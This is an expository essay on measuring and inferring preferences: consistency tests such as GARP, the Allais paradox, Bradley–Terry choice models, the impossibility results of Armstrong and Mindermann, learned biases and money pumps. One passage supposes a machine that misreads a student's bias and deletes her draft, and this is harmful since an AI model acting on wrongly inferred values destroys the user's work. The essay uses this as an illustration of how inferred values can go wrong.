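In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide a budget of points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds. Participants knew that a random draw would decide which account paid out. Consistency scores varied widely, and younger, richer or more educated people tended to score higher. Households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and occupation. This suggests that the score reflects something about decisions outside the laboratory, though managing wealth may also give people practice at this kind of task.

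Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Ever Since Allais*. In it, 168 Californian students each made 50 choices involving three accounts that were equally likely to pay out. Only 27 students (16%) satisfied GARP exactly, but most came close. The median CCEI was 0.968, and 63% of students scored above 0.95.

Every student who violated GARP had at least one direct contradiction between two rounds, like Anna's. With three accounts, a person could have only longer cycles, in which three or more choices conflict when taken together but no two conflict on their own. Some theories of choice predict this pattern because they allow people to have complete but intransitive preferences. Dembo and colleagues conclude that these theories can't explain their data, and they take direct contradictions as a sign that preferences are incomplete, although careless mistakes would produce them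 too.

Choi and colleagues list several reasons why someone might violate GARP. She may miscalculate, misclick, or use a rule of thumb that works badly for some budgets. Something that matters to her but isn't in the description of the options may also have changed between rounds. If Anna learned between rounds that her rent was going up, her two divisions might make sense. The score is the same in each case, and it doesn't show whether she would stand by her choices.

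### Allais's gambles

GARP treats a gamble like a basket of groceries. Expected utility theory demands more, because people must value each gamble at its expected utility. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais surveyed people about hypothetical gambles that put this demand under strain. His best-known example has two pairs, with prizes in francs:

| Gamble | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
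|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because 10% and 11% feel much the same and D's prize is five times as large. Write u(500), u(100) and u(0) for the utilities of the prizes. After collecting terms, the two choices imply

A over B: 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

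D over C: 0.11u(100) < 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

No set of utilities fits both choices, however cautious or greedy the person is. The two pairs of gambles differ only in the payoff of an 89% chance that both gambles in a pair share. That chance pays 100 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, a shared chance shouldn't affect the choice.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) takes the example to suggest that expected utility is better viewed as a theory of how rational people should choose than of how people do choose. Allais, more radically, meant the example as an argument about rational people, who he thought could choose A and D.

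Random error can produce some apparent violations of independence. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, only 20% of people preferred an 80% chance of 4,000 to a certain 3,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so independence requires the same choice in both. But *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) explains that dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. People who maximize expected utility but judge each gamble with some random error will then make more mistakes on the second pair. If they all had the same utility function, these mistakes would move the share choosing the chance of 4,000 from 20% towards 50%, but not past it.

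Lim and Strzalecki use pairs with equal differences in expected utility, so that errors affect both pairs equally. Their version replaces the 80% chance of 4,000 with a gamble with a 20% chance of 4,000, a 75% chance of 3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. Allais's pairs already have this property, because A differs from B exactly as C differs from D. If errors were the only problem, the same share of people would choose A as choose C.

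### Expected utility on many budgets

Allais's example tests one axiom with two questions. To test expected utility on a whole set of choices, Dembo and colleagues calculated a version of the CCEI that measures how far the budgets must shrink before some expected-utility function fits.

They also scored the choices against a requirement of intermediate strictness, which forbids choosing a gamble when a plainly better one is available. Suppose a token that pays $1 on heads costs 10 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails costs 20 cents. Buying one heads token and two tails tokens costs 50 cents and gives an even chance of $1 or $2. Two heads tokens and one tails token give the same chances for 40 cents. GARP can't detect this mistake, because a person who liked winning on tails might buy the more expensive combination every time.

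| What a utility function must do | Students who pass exactly | Students who score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the choices (GARP) | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Also never favour a plainly worse gamble | 0% | 28.0% |
| Also have the expected-utility form | 0% | 16.1% |

Expected utility does much worse than GARP, but independence is not the main reason. Most of the drop comes in the middle row. For 85% of the students, the shortfall up to that point was larger than the further loss from requiring expected utility, and 65 of the 168 had no further loss. Most of the many theories that economists developed in response to Allais relax independence but keep the other requirements, so they can't explain most of the drop. Dembo and colleagues cite an analysis of the same data by Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, in which expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in choices and its rivals captured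 85.2%.

Those students knew the odds, but Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people also dislike unknown odds. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) looks for this dislike in data from an earlier experiment by Ahn and colleagues. Its 154 participants also divided money among three accounts over 50 rounds. They knew that account 2 had a one-third chance of paying out, but for accounts 1 and 3 they knew only that the two chances added up to two-thirds.

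Suppose account 1 is the cheapest and account 3 the most expensive, and someone puts the most tokens in account 2. An expected-utility maximizer would do this only if she thought account 1's chance was below a third. Then the prices of accounts 1 and 3 swap, and she again puts the most in account 2, which makes sense only if she thinks account 3's chance is below a third. She can't consistently believe both, because the two chances add up to two thirds. Her choices can still satisfy GARP if each portfolio was unaffordable in the round where she didn't choose it. In that case some utility function fits her choices, but no expected-utility function with fixed beliefs does.

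Overall, the participants were about as consistent as those who knew the odds. 13% satisfied GARP exactly, and none satisfied expected utility. The share scoring above 0.9 for expected utility was 28.6%, which rose to 68.2% when the researchers allowed functions that treat the unknown odds as if they varied from choice to choice. One participant, who nearly always bought similar amounts in the two accounts with unknown odds, scored 0.943 on GARP and 0.660 on expected utility. An adviser who used an expected-utility function for this person would ignore a strong and regular pattern in the choices, whether or not it is a mistake.

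### Tests that random choosers pass

If almost anyone would pass a consistency test, passing it is weak evidence that someone is maximizing a utility function. A test's power is the probability that it will detect someone who isn't, and researchers often estimate power by simulating people who choose at random.

Anna's two rounds are a weak test. A person who clicks at random on each budget line contradicts herself only if the stranger gets more than $40 in round 1, which happens a third of the time, and less than $40 in round 2, which happens half the time, so she passes five times out of six. If round 2 offered $100 instead of $40, nobody could fail, because everything affordable in round 1 would also be affordable in round 2 with money to spare. More rounds make the test much stronger, as long as the budgets cross, because fifty rounds contain 1,225 pairs and each pair is another chance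 for a contradiction.

Tests of expected utility need still more care. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but never violated the intermediate requirement. With two accounts, more than 80% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility, so a real person's score of 0.9 would be poor evidence that she maximizes it. With three accounts, just over 20% did. The students' small further losses with three accounts are therefore informative, because people who ignored expected utility would usually have lost more.

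The same caution applies to machines. Andrews describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, had average CCEI scores above 0.997, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But the tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a richer set of tasks might reveal more contradictions.

Someone who follows a simple rule can pass even a test with high power. Suppose a bored participant always clicks the middle of the budget line. She spends half her money on herself and half on the stranger, as would someone maximizing the product of their two payoffs. Her choices satisfy GARP however many rounds she plays, so Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that when people cope with a complex problem in this way, the preferences they reveal may not be their real ones.

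### Answers that break no axiom

When people choose from budgets, GARP detects every set of choices that no utility function can fit. But for gambles, Lim and Strzalecki show that a finite set of answers can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms even though no expected-utility function fits the answers. Their simplest example is Allais's pattern.

Suppose the researcher has only two answers, A over B and D over C. No gamble appears in both, so there is no cycle. Independence doesn't apply, because neither pair can be made by mixing the other with a third gamble. A program that checked the answers against each axiom in turn would find no violation.

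The conflict comes from a comparison the researcher never asked about. Let P be 100 million for certain, and let Q be a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. All four of Allais's gambles are mixtures that contain P or Q:

| Gamble | With an 11% chance | With an 89% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | P | 100 million |
| B | Q | 100 million |
| C | P | nothing |
| D | Q | nothing |

If the person prefers P to Q, independence requires her to choose C over D. If she prefers Q to P, it requires her to choose B over A, and if she finds P and Q equally good, she must be indifferent within both pairs. Whatever she says about P and Q will conflict with an answer she has already given, but the axioms can't be used to detect the conflict until she compares P and Q.

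Asking more questions doesn't necessarily make inconsistency easier to detect. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range, some expected-utility function will fit the answers with probability one, whatever people choose. This is because each new gamble brings new prizes, whose utilities the researcher can set freely. In choices13k, a very large dataset of choices between random gambles, 4,741 people answered at least two questions, but none faced a set of questions that could have exposed a violation. When the utility function also had to rank more money above less, 2,035 people could have failed the test, and 414 did.

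To test expected utility, a researcher should reuse the same few prizes in different combinations, as Allais did. Searching directly for a utility function is also better than checking the axioms one by one. Each answer becomes an inequality between expected utilities, with the utilities of the prizes as the unknowns. Linear programming, a standard computer method, then either finds utilities that satisfy every inequality or shows that none exist.

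## Fitting a utility function and finding the others that fit equally well

If Anna's answers pass these tests, at least one utility function fits them, and usually many do. For example, Afriat's formula produces only one of the many functions that fit a set of budget choices. How much the functions have in common depends on the questions she answered and on assumptions about her that nobody can check by watching what she does.

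### Rankings and standard gambles

Suppose Anna prefers the food bank to the library and the library to the opera. Any three decreasing numbers fit her ranking, such as 2, 1 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0.

An adviser can use any of these functions to pick one charity for Anna, but not to weigh one large gain against several small ones. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two chatbots. The first corrects a dangerous medical error, and the second has better spelling and style in two less important answers. Someone who compares them answer by answer will prefer the second chatbot two times out of three. If the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements 0.2 each, the first chatbot is much better overall, but a list of preferred answers doesn't show how much better each one is. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only such lists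 can always pick the best chatbot.

A standard gamble, like the earlier one between Cardiff and Amsterdam, measures the sizes. The researcher gives Anna's favourite charity a utility of 1 and her least favourite a utility of 0. He then asks whether she would rather have a grant go to the library for certain or take a gamble in which it goes to the food bank with some probability and otherwise to the opera. If the food bank's chance is 90% she takes the gamble, and if it is 50% she sticks with the library. He narrows the range until she finds the two equally good, say at 70%. Then

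u(library) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Once he has fixed the two ends of the scale, 0.7 is the only number that fits for the library. If he had set the ends at 20 and 30, the library would get 27.

He can also check the answer. Suppose the same method gives a museum a utility of 0.35. Anna should then find the museum as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the library and a 50% chance of the opera, because half of 0.7 is 0.35. People who choose as Allais's subjects did will often fail such checks. They give certainty extra weight, and a standard gamble always compares something certain with something risky, so it tends to overstate the middle option's utility for them. Even for someone who passes every check, 0.7 combines how much she likes the library with how she feels about risk. An adviser needs that combination to choose between gambles, but it may mislead one who wants to know how much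 she likes the library.

### Choices that vary

Real people don't switch cleanly from one answer to the other at 70%. In an experiment that Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published in 1951, people sometimes accepted a bet and sometimes refused the same bet. Mosteller and Nogee assumed that a bet someone accepted about half the time was exactly as good to that person as refusing, and estimated utilities from these bets. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reports that, for the other bets, people did not always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but chose it more often when the difference was larger.

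The Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952, makes this relationship exact:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

When the gap between the utilities is 0, a person chooses A 50% of the time. A gap of 1 raises this to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

The researcher fits the model by working backwards from the percentages. Suppose Anna chooses the food bank over the library 73 times out of 100, and the library over the opera equally often. Each gap in utility is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1, so he can give the opera 0, the library 1 and the food bank 2. She should then choose the food bank over the opera about 88 times out of 100. If she does so only 60 times, no three numbers fit exactly, but he can use a computer to find the three that make her choices most probable.

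Adding 5 to every utility would change nothing, since the formula uses only the gaps between utilities. With n options, the researcher therefore has n − 1 numbers to adjust and n(n − 1)/2 percentages to explain (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). For 16 options, that is 15 numbers for 120 percentages, so the model can easily turn out to be wrong. It fails, for instance, if someone's usual choices form a cycle, as the winning moves do in rock-paper-scissors.

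One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model is to assume that each time Anna chooses, a random amount is added to each option's utility and she picks the higher total. If the random amounts follow a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is Bradley–Terry. If they follow the ordinary bell curve, the result is the model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, as *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) explains. The two models make similar predictions in the middle of the range. Given Anna's two 73% results, Thurstone's model predicts that she will choose the food bank over the opera 89% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 88%. The predictions differ more when one option is far better. For a gap of 5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, Bradley–Terry predicts that she will pick the worse option about once in 150 choices, while Thurstone's model predicts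 about once in 1,000.

### What a 73% choice rate can mean

It is tempting to treat the gap as a measure of how strongly Anna prefers the food bank. But the gap also depends on how random her choices are. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general formula with an extra number, σ, for the size of the random amounts:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))/σ)

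Her choices determine only the ratio of the utility difference to σ. Suppose Ben slightly prefers the food bank and thinks hard about every choice, so his utility difference and σ are both 1. Clara strongly prefers it but fills in the form while watching television, so hers are both 10. Both will choose the food bank 73% of the time, and a researcher who ignores σ will conclude they care about it equally.

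Rawat and Rust explain that economists often treat the random amounts as things that matter to the person but that the researcher can't observe. A large σ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the person chose carelessly. If Anna chooses the library whenever she has just been reading to her niece, her choices will look random to the researcher even though each one is deliberate.

Choice rates reveal the least about how strong a preference is when nearly everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the percentages are about the same, Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as about equally large. To measure strength directly, they asked people what they would pay to improve chatbot answers, using over 25,000 pairs of answers. They then trained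 one model on these amounts and another on choices alone. The model trained on amounts had 56% less squared error when predicting amounts for new pairs. It had an advantage because it was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, if choices had already captured how much people cared, the difference should have been small.

Some randomness has nothing to do with the options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) allows for some probability that a language model ignores both options and in effect flips a coin. A choice rate of 73% then fits either a utility gap of 1 with no coin flips or an overwhelming preference with coin flips 54% of the time. Looking at more pairs would help distinguish the two, because if the model flipped a coin 54% of the time, no option could win more than 73% of its comparisons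 in the long run.

A person who never wavers causes the opposite problem. If Anna always chooses the food bank, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the researcher is left with only a ranking. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) contains a related result about agents that are still learning how to act well. If an observer assumes only that the average loss from an agent's mistakes shrinks towards zero, then in general the observer can learn which action the agent likes best in each situation, but not how it ranks the rest.

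Without some assumption about the randomness in Anna's choices, even the ranking is uncertain. Suppose that on average she values the library 1 unit more than the food bank. On 73% of days, her mood adds 2 units to the food bank's value, which puts it ahead by 1. On the other days, her mood subtracts 5.4 units from the food bank's value, which puts the library ahead by 6.4. The effects of her moods average out to about zero, yet she chooses the food bank 73% of the time.

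Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can rule this out. People usually decide faster when one option is much better. If Anna's moods worked as I just supposed, she would choose the library quickly and the food bank slowly. If she is slower when she chooses the library, the researcher can conclude that she likes the food bank at least as much, whatever the distribution of the randomness. This assumes that faster choices reflect larger differences in how much she likes the options, but she may also choose quickly because she has stopped paying attention.

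### The last apple

All these methods require a list of options, and somebody has to decide how to describe each option. In a 1993 article on the consistency of choice, Sen considered a dinner guest like the earlier one, who won't take the last apple in the bowl. No utility function fits her choices if the options are just "apple" and "nothing", but fuller descriptions make one easy to find. Taking an apple and leaving another for somebody else gets 2, taking nothing gets 1, and taking the last apple gets 0.

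Any behaviour can fit a utility function if the options are described finely enough. Suppose a man drinks green tea if the last bus he saw had an even number and black tea if it had an odd one. If we describe each option as "drinking this tea after seeing that bus", and assign 1 to whatever he does and 0 to whatever he doesn't, he maximizes a utility function. The same method works for a falling stone. But we can't write the man's function down without already knowing what he will do.

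Economists usually describe options only by the goods they contain. Doing so would prevent this, but it would also make the guest's polite choices count as inconsistent.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a less drastic limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He would count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple deprives somebody else, which is a reason to treat it differently from taking one of several, but the number on a bus gives no reason to prefer one tea to another. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different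 outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Under Broome's limit, that depends on whether avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference.

Broome's rule therefore requires a judgement about which preferences are rational. Anyone who agrees with David Hume that no preference is contrary to reason has to allow every distinction, and transitivity then rules out nothing. A researcher could try to avoid the judgement by using whatever distinctions matter to the person and checking them against new choices. If the guest cares about leaving something for others, she should usually decline the last pear and the last slice of cake as well. If she takes them, the fuller description was probably added only to make the function fit her earlier choices.

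Redescription also creates comparisons that no choice can settle. A complete ranking has to compare taking the last apple with taking an apple and leaving another, but nobody choosing from a bowl ever has both options. A strict behaviourist therefore has no evidence about which one the person prefers.

Sen gave another example in which the list of options matters for a different reason. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. He would leave because of what he had learned about his host, not out of politeness. Sen concluded that an observer can't judge whether choices are consistent without some idea of what the person is trying to do.

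Choices also depend on beliefs. Schwarz imagines someone who takes a cup of petrol, mistaking it for a cup of water. An observer would have to know something about the person besides this choice to dismiss it as a mistake.

### A smoker, a cigarette and a piece of gum

Take a smoker who picks the cigarette whenever someone offers him a cigarette or a piece of nicotine gum. Here are three explanations:

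| Explanation | Utility of cigarette | Utility of gum | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational agent who wants cigarettes | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the higher utility |
| An anti-rational agent who wants gum | 0 | 1 | Takes whatever has the lower utility |
| A creature of habit who wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Does what he always does |

All three explanations predict that he will take the cigarette every time. Yet a friend who wanted to give him what he wants should bring cigarettes to the rational agent and gum to the anti-rational one, and needn't bring the creature of habit anything. (Selfish and even spiteful functions can fit Anna's gifts in much the same way.)

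Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem arises for any behaviour. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which serves as the utility function, and a "planner", the rule by which the person turns rewards into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. They suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Every reward function still fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the same behaviour. Further observation can't help, since the observer can already predict everything the person would do.

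This is worse than not knowing the zero and the unit of a utility function, because those don't affect which option is best. An assistant that knows nothing about the person's planner could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any course of action could cause.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

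Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose between these explanations by taking the simplest, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, even though most people would dismiss the anti-rational smoker as far-fetched. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

The anti-rational smoker is the rational one with a minus sign added to the utilities and another to the rule for choosing. The same change can be made for anybody. If a program describes a person's true values and how she pursues them, a program of almost the same length describes the opposite values and an opposite way of choosing, and fits her behavior equally well.

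The explanation that a person acts from habit and wants nothing is also simple. Any explanation of the person's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. Adding a few symbols to a program that reproduces the behaviour turns it into this explanation, so no other can be much shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation would be longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of someone's behaviour would include the payments, but wouldn't show how much of each was due to bias.

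This last argument is a conjecture, and I find it the least convincing part. If people have something like values and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour may describe both. The program for the creature of habit would then be slightly longer, because it would contain the true program plus a few symbols. A similar argument would count against simplicity in physics, where one could suppose that the universe began empty and that a single law lists everything that happened afterwards. But the argument from the two minus signs still holds. Even if simplicity favours a person's real values over their opposites, it does so by only a few symbols, which seems a poor basis for deciding whether to bring a smoker cigarettes or gum.

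### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. The most common one in statistical work, used in the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the anti-rational smoker.

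The assumption is often good enough. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16–24%. But drivers are fairly good at getting where they want to go, and the assumption is less suitable for people who often fail to do what they want, such as smokers trying to quit.

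An observer who is wrong about the kind of mistake a person makes can infer a bizarre utility function. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. An observer who assumed instead that the student overvalues immediate pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing all night. A machine acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

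Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn people's biases instead of having to assume them. They simulated agents walking around mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted, and half of them also made random slips. The researchers inferred the rewards from the agents' behaviour, then worked out how much a perfect planner would collect by relying on the inferred rewards. The scores are averages over all the kinds of agent:

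| What the researchers assumed about the agents | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| They take better actions more often | 79.7% |
| They plan in the same unknown way in every maze | 2.6% |
| The same, and their planning is close to perfect | 86.4% |
| The same unknown way, with the true rewards given for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes | 89.5% |

Learning the biases worked well, but only with some further assumption or information. Without it, the inferred rewards were nearly worthless as rewards, but they still helped predict actions. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards in place, the method that scored 2.6% correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfect planners' actions, while the method that assumed near-perfect planning predicted only 63.6%. So one model can predict an agent's actions better than another, even in new situations, yet be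 much worse at identifying what the agent wants.

### Changing the situation

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists extra environments among the things that can narrow down the rewards behind someone's behaviour, so an observer might learn more by watching the smoker in many situations. If the smoker always reaches for the packet on the left, swapping the packets will expose the habit. Raising the price of cigarettes will show how much a rational smoker is willing to give up for one. But neither change will distinguish a rational smoker from an anti-rational one who minimizes the opposite utility function, because both will do the same thing at every price. Shah and colleagues make the same point about their mazes, which is why they needed a further assumption.

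Experiments can sometimes distinguish between more specific explanations. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a gambler who chooses between slot machines and learns from what he thinks he has won. Suppose a machine pays out 40% of the time and he mistakes a quarter of his losses for wins. He will think he wins 55% of the time. If he makes the same error on every machine, an observer who sees only which machines he plays can never distinguish him from a gambler who makes no errors and whose machines really pay out as often as the first gambler thinks his do.

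A gambler with confirmation bias is more likely to dismiss a loss when he already trusts the machine. To test for this bias, the observer can rig a trusted machine to lose many times in a row. A clear-sighted gambler will give up on it, but one with a strong enough bias will keep playing. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the gambler trusts the machine enough at first, a long enough losing run makes the test as reliable as the observer likes. The test doesn't work for every bias. A gambler who overlooks some of his wins but never mistakes a loss for a win will react to the losing run just as a clear-sighted one would. The observer also has to assume that the gambler wants to win, since somebody who enjoyed losing would keep playing too.

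### What people say about their own mistakes

The smoker may say that he wishes he could stop. An observer who assumes that people usually mean what they say about their regrets can then distinguish a contented smoker from a reluctant one. The observer needs this assumption because speech is also behaviour, and an anti-rational agent who spoke as perversely as he acted would say the opposite of what he wanted. The assumption is easier to accept if the smoker also pays for a clinic and asks his sister to hide his cigarettes. Someone who insists that he only wants to smoke then has to explain why he says and does these things.

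People's accounts of their mistakes can also be wrong or unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that their answers about their values can change with the order of the questions. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with arguments about Allais's gambles in 1974, some changed their minds about which choices were rational. The smoker may call smoking a mistake at the clinic and a pleasure at the pub, and a researcher who fits a function to only one of these statements is assuming it is the one to believe.

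## Deciding whether an inconsistency is a mistake or part of the person's values

When Anna's answers conflict, a researcher can ask her to change one, or keep them all and give up on fitting a single function. Many economists and philosophers would ask her to change one. They argue that a trader can get someone with inconsistent preferences to pay for nothing through a series of swaps that the person finds acceptable.

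### A penny for the same slice of pizza

Suppose Ben prefers mushroom pizza to pepper, pepper to olive, and olive to mushroom. He has a mushroom slice. A waiter offers to swap it for olive, and Ben agrees. The waiter then offers pepper for the olive slice, and Ben agrees again. Finally, the waiter offers mushroom for the pepper slice and a penny. Ben prefers mushroom, so he pays. He now has a mushroom slice again and a penny less, and the waiter can repeat the same offers.

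A money pump is a series of trades that a person's preferences lead them to accept, even though it leaves them with a sure loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, though he concedes that his argument for continuity, one of those axioms, is only almost a money pump.

Ben's cycle alone isn't enough for the pump to work. He must prefer mushroom to pepper by more than a penny's worth, and he must care about the penny. His tastes must stay the same throughout, so that he doesn't tire of olives or start to enjoy the swapping. He must also care only about what he ends up with. If he hates paying for something he could have kept, then "mushroom that I had to buy back" is a different option from "mushroom", and he can refuse the last trade without contradicting himself. Gustafsson replies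 with a rule much like Broome's, that two outcomes count as different only if a rational person could care about the difference, and he thinks a rational person couldn't care about this one.

Ben can also avoid losing a penny to the waiter by thinking ahead, if he knows which offers are coming. He can see that if he accepts pepper in the second trade, he will go on to pay the penny and end up with mushroom. He prefers the olive slice he would already have from the first trade, so he takes the olive slice, refuses the pepper and pays nothing.

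Gustafsson answers with a pump that works on people who think ahead. This time the waiter announces up to three offers and will leave as soon as Ben accepts one. The first is to go away for a penny and let Ben keep his mushroom slice. If Ben refuses, the waiter will offer pepper for the mushroom, and if Ben refuses that too, olive for the mushroom. Ben works backwards:

1. At the last offer he would take the olive slice, because he prefers olive to mushroom.
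2. Refusing pepper therefore means getting olive, and he prefers pepper, so he would accept the second offer.
3. Refusing to pay therefore means getting pepper, and he prefers mushroom to pepper by more than a penny, so he pays.

Ben has paid to keep his own slice because he can't trust himself not to swap it. If small changes in his wealth don't affect his tastes, he could lose more than a million dollars over a longer series of offers.

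Ben's one remaining way to avoid the pump is to decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. But when he is offered the olive slice, he prefers it to the slice in his hand, so sticking to the plan means choosing what he likes less. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he thinks only the options still open to a person should guide their next choice. Anyone who thinks it can be rational to keep a resolution against a present preference will find the pump less convincing.

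Ben might also ask why losing the penny should bother him. He considered every trade in the first pump an improvement, and the last was worth more than a penny to him. To call the result a loss, he has to trust his preference for money more than his preferences about pizza, and the cycle gives him no reason to do that. He could as easily conclude that his preference for money is the mistake. Most people in his place would mind losing the penny, but the case for repairing their preferences then depends on what they think of those preferences when they see them together, and a researcher can only find that out by asking.

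The pump also doesn't show which preference to repair. Reversing any one of Ben's three preferences removes the cycle, and each reversal puts a different topping first:

| Preference Ben reverses | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Olive over mushroom | Mushroom, pepper, olive |
| Mushroom over pepper | Pepper, olive, mushroom |
| Pepper over olive | Olive, mushroom, pepper |

Few people meet such a waiter, either. Gustafsson regards this as irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on who happens to make them offers. It matters more to an adviser, because if Ben's cycle is unlikely ever to cost him money, removing it does him little good, and an adviser who changes the wrong preference to remove it will order him the wrong pizza.

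### What people do when they see their own violations

Leonard Savage, who devised his own version of expected utility theory, broke one of its rules when he first faced Allais's gambles. He then changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines how he convinced himself of this.

In Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment, most subjects kept their original choices after reading the arguments. The experiment had only 29 subjects, and no money depended on their choices. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments that met modern standards and also found that people often stood by their violations.

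Other researchers have found people much more willing to repair their inconsistencies. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) explained six axioms, including transitivity and independence, to 110 people, mostly students, before showing them any gambles. For each axiom, participants could let the rule make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. About 85% chose the rule. To test whether participants would accept any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% accepted these "control axioms".

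The participants then chose between gambles the researchers had selected because people often violate the axioms on them. Those who had endorsed an axiom violated it about as often as those who hadn't. Whenever someone violated an axiom they had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the axiom and their choices on one screen and let them change either, both or neither. Of the 468 conflicts, people resolved 47% by changing their choices to fit the axiom and 13% by giving up the axiom, and they left 37% unresolved.

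People changed their choices in 66% of conflicts with transitivity but only 34% of conflicts with independence. They left 47% of the independence conflicts unresolved. Fatigue may explain some of the unresolved conflicts, because people left more unresolved towards the end, though that difference could be due to chance.

An online version with 500 participants casts more doubt on independence. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, but did the same for its opposite equally often, so some were probably just following whatever rule they were shown. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about as likely to do either (27% against 30%). If violations of independence were mostly mistakes, the careful reasoners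 should have been the most likely to correct them.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and posed the same choice in several ways. For instance, one screen might show a gamble whose prize was another gamble, and another only the final chances. If a student's answers differed, the researchers displayed them together and, without stating any rules, asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students whose choices formed a cycle could rank the options instead. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students invited back repeated the whole procedure. Their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and their cycles from 38.1% to 5.3%.

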